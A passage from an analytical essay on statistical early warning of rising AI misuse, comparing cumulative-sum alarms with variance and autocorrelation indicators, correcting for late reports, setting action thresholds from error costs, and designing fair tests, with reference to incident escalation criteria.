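After the same shift from 10 to 15, the rise in variance takes about 34 weeks of data to reach two standard errors, while the rise in the mean takes two weeks. Variance and autocorrelation can therefore give an earlier warning than the cumulative sum only if the system loses stability while its average stays nearly flat, as before a fold. When events trigger further events, the average rises along with the branching ratio, so the cumulative sum can detect the change too.

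The cumulative sum reacts only after a shift starts, but that may still be early enough. If weekly reports climb from 10 by one a week, the alarm goes off in week seven, at 17 reports. A platform whose support staff can cope with up to 30 reports a week would then have 13 weeks left before reaching that limit. If reports jump to 30 overnight, the alarm gives no lead time.

The baseline has to change with exposure. If use doubles, the expected count is 20 and the reference value 24.66, and growth in use alone will trigger an alarm if the monitor keeps the old values. Clustering also makes false alarms more frequent. If the variance is twice the mean, they come more than once a year instead of once in six years. The Loss of Control Observatory's counts had about 1.8 times the Poisson variance, so anyone monitoring them this way would need a higher limit, chosen by simulating records with the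 same clustering. The cumulative sum gives a result every week from the data available then, unlike the changepoint detection that Abraham and colleagues applied to a finished record of deepfake incidents.

### Correcting for late reports

Recent counts are too low because some reports have not arrived yet. Epidemiologists correct for this by *nowcasting*. They use past cases to estimate what share of reports usually arrives within one week, two weeks and so on, then use those shares to estimate the final count. If 40% of reports usually arrive within one week, a count of six after one week gives an estimated total of about 15.

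This can create a false rise in variance, as in the deepfake series. A neater solution for a cumulative sum is to leave the count unchanged and reduce the reference value. The monitor compares six reports with 40% of 12.33, or 4.93, and recalculates the total as more reports for each week come in.

Suppose the share of events reported rises to 70% after two weeks, 90% after three and 100% after four. After a shift from 10 to 15 events a week, an uncorrected cumulative sum would raise the alarm in week seven and a corrected one in week five, compared with week four if the data were complete. The correction recovers two of the three weeks lost to reporting delays, but it can't provide a warning before the events have begun. The same delays affect variance and autocorrelation, which have no equally simple correction because a partial count contains a different mixture of real fluctuation and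 chance from a complete one.

The method assumes that the delays don't change. If a new reporting form raises the same-week share from 40% to 60%, an ordinary week produces six early reports instead of four, and the correction turns them into an estimated total of 15, the level the platform was worried about.

### Watching the causes

A monitor can also track factors that lead to misuse, such as the release of a face-swapping tool, its downloads or the price of a ready-made fraud kit. Of the approaches discussed here, only this one could warn of a sudden outside shock. Variance and autocorrelation miss such shocks, and the cumulative sum detects them only after the first victims have been harmed.

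*Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* describes a system for COVID-19 outbreaks in the United States that combines many proxies, such as Google searches, into a weekly score. The system uses proxies that tracked past outbreaks and predicts a new one when the score passes a threshold. Combining several proxies helps prevent false alarms when one rises for an unrelated reason, as searches often do.

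Such a system must be trained on many past outbreaks, and there are not yet enough in AI misuse. Releases are also too common to be a useful alarm on their own. At least nine new models and agent tools came out during the Observatory's first five months, so an alarm that stayed on for four weeks after each could have been on nearly all the time. A more specific indicator would be whether the new tool makes a known fraud cheaper or more convincing. A developer can test this before release and so choose how long the lead time is. For agents, the recovery tests on copies can serve the same purpose.

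### Warnings that come too late to act on

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, asked whether variance and autocorrelation rise early enough for managers to prevent a shift. In their model of the sport fishery in northern Wisconsin, either angling or building along the shore could cause the shift. Managers can cut angling quickly but can reverse shoreline building only gradually. The indicators rose strongly only once the shift had begun, and Biggs and colleagues concluded that this was often too late to prevent it.

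Which driver caused the shift mattered a great deal. Biggs told Kalaugher (2009) that the indicators may be useful only for shifts "driven by variables that can be rapidly manipulated". Biggs and colleagues found that waiting for visible damage is often too late as well. They recommended that researchers define critical levels of an indicator, because a manager can't tell from a rise alone when to act. They also recommended that societies learn to respond faster.

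AI has both kinds of driver. A company that hosts a model can withdraw a feature or restrict an agent's permissions within hours, so a warning may still be useful after the shift has started. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are on thousands of private computers, so action against that kind of misuse has to come before release, and signals in the misuse data can't help with it.

*From trends to optimized forecasts* divides the time needed between a warning and the shift into the time to decide and the time before the action takes effect. If a platform needs two weeks to agree on a new identity check and six to introduce it, a warning six weeks ahead comes two weeks too late to prevent the shift. It may still help the platform adapt, for example by hiring more fraud investigators to reduce the damage.

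### What false alarms and misses cost

The losses from the two kinds of error determine a threshold for acting on a warning. *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data* does this for epidemics by assigning losses to acting too early, acting too late, and correctly acting or waiting. Let F be the extra loss from acting when no shift comes, and M the extra loss from not acting when one does. If p is the probability of a shift, acting is better when pM > (1 − p)F, which means when p > F/(F + M).

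In the earlier example, where shifts follow 5% of months, the probability of a shift was about 16% after a warning and about 2% without one. Suppose a closer inspection of recent cases means a loss of 1 if it proves needless, and skipping it means a loss of 20 if a shift comes. The inspection is worthwhile when the probability of a shift is above 1/21, or 4.8%, so the team should inspect only after a warning. Suspending the service might mean a loss of 10 against the same 20, which raises the threshold to 33%, so a warning isn't enough to justify it. For a precaution with a loss of 1 against 100, the threshold is about 1%, so the team should always take it. A warning is useful only when the threshold lies between 2% and 16%, because otherwise the team would do the same thing with or without it.

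These figures depend on the assumed starting probability of 5%. Proverbio and colleagues, citing *Operationalising early warning signals for effective decision-making* by Alibakhshi and colleagues (2026), stress the need for a starting probability. For AI misuse it is mostly guesswork, so it would be sensible to try several values and see whether the decision changes.

The same reasoning applies to choosing the limit for a cumulative sum. In the fraud example, lowering it from 10 to 6 would raise the alarm about a week and a half sooner on average, but false alarms would come about once a year instead of once every six years. If a real shift happens every five years, the platform would get nearly four extra false alarms for each shift it detects sooner. The lower limit is worth using if a week of undetected fraud costs more than about two and a half false alarms.

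Different responses can therefore have different thresholds. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* observes that reviewing laboratory preparedness is cheap and useful even if the alarm is false, so more false alarms are acceptable for a review than for a large deployment of staff. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* finds that even users who dislike false alerts do best with an alert threshold well below the level of shaking that causes damage. If the threshold is set at that level, the most common result is a missed alert.

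The points assigned to each outcome can decide whether a warning system looks worthwhile. *An Early Warning System for Flood Detection Using Critical Slowing Down* gave 0.5 points for an early signal, 0.3 for a late one and −0.2 for a false alarm. Its best threshold produced ten early signals, two late ones and six false alarms, for a total of 4.4. If a false alarm had counted as −1, the same results would have totalled −0.4, slightly below the zero for having no system.

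A warning system can also change people's behaviour when it gives no warning. Diekert, Heyen and colleagues (2025), in *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?*, modelled people who exploit a resource, such as a fish stock, and receive a signal when an indicator passes a trigger value. The warning system made them more careful at first, but when no signal came they could take more risk, which could raise the overall chance of tipping. An AI operator might likewise give agents wider access because a monitor has raised no alarm, which would be a serious mistake if the monitor tends to miss real shifts.

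### Which patterns should trigger escalation

Most incident rules deal with single events. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose eight criteria that an assessor would apply in order. The assessor would first check that AI was a cause and that the case is within scope, which rules out military use, for example. A few kinds of event, such as the theft of model weights or a developer's loss of control over a system, would trigger escalation immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm. For the rest, the assessor would consider whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, whether containing it requires several countries to act, and whether irreversible harm extends beyond one country. Near misses could justify an alert if they reveal a risk that other developers share.

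The pattern criterion is the closest to a statistical warning. Gomez and Machado mention accumulating harms, failures with a shared cause and "frequency acceleration", in which incidents come faster and faster. For persistent problems such as non-consensual deepfakes, they say that somebody still has to define an acceptable baseline and the change that should trigger escalation. A cumulative sum needs the same numbers, and writing them down would be useful even if nobody calculated a variance.

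Their other requirement is that someone can see incidents across several companies. Suppose reports at each of five companies rise from 10 to 12 a week. A cumulative sum tuned to this small rise, with its limit set at the same 58-to-1 evidence as before, would take 22 weeks to detect it at a single company but five weeks on the pooled counts. Pooling works only if the companies use the same definitions, and even then the data would miss some patterns. Gomez and Machado found that certain state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and only intelligence services and journalists had detected them.

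### A fair test for AI data

A test should begin with a written definition of a shift, such as a rise of at least 50% in the rate of a certain misuse per million sessions, compared with the previous six months, that lasts at least 12 weeks. It should also specify when a warning must come to count as correct, perhaps two to twelve weeks before the rise starts. As *From trends to optimized forecasts* argues, a prediction that something will tip at an unspecified time cannot be tested. A definition like this covers lasting rises of every kind, but the indicators might work only on shifts that involve feedback and hysteresis, so researchers should separately mark the shifts for which there is independent evidence of both.

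To avoid the prosecutor's fallacy, the researchers should choose the series before looking at any indicator, and include every category of misuse on every platform they can get data for, whether or not it shifted.

The indicators may use only data that a monitor would have had at the time. Proverbio and colleagues set a good example in the bee study by calculating each indicator from a window that began with the first measurement and grew as data arrived, and by removing trends without using later data. Incident data need a further precaution because editors add entries for past incidents and revise existing ones. A test on today's version of a database would include reports that the monitor would not yet have had, so the researchers need archived copies from each week, or at least the date each entry was added.

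The test should then compare variance and autocorrelation with the plain mean and a cumulative-sum alarm, both adjusted for exposure and late reports. Each method's threshold should be set on one group of series and its performance scored on another, with all thresholds giving the same number of false alarms per year. Otherwise a method could score better just by raising the alarm more often. The score would be the share of shifts caught within the window and the lead time left after subtracting response time. Alarms raised after a shift starts should count separately as detections, and the cumulative sum will probably do much better than the other methods on these.

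Finding enough shifts to compare two methods is difficult. If one method catches 70% of shifts, another catches 50%, and the two disagree on 40% of cases, a study would need about 75 shifts to have a good chance of establishing the difference. The shifts also have to be reasonably independent. If one model release raises 20 kinds of misuse in the same week, that is closer to one event than to 20. Proverbio and colleagues similarly treated each colony, rather than each temperature reading, as the unit of evidence.

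No public AI record comes close to this number. A large platform might, if it has kept several years of logs for hundreds of abuse categories. Simulated communities of agents are the other realistic option, because researchers can repeat the experiment many times. They would still have to repeat any success on real misuse, where offenders adapt and nobody controls the driver.
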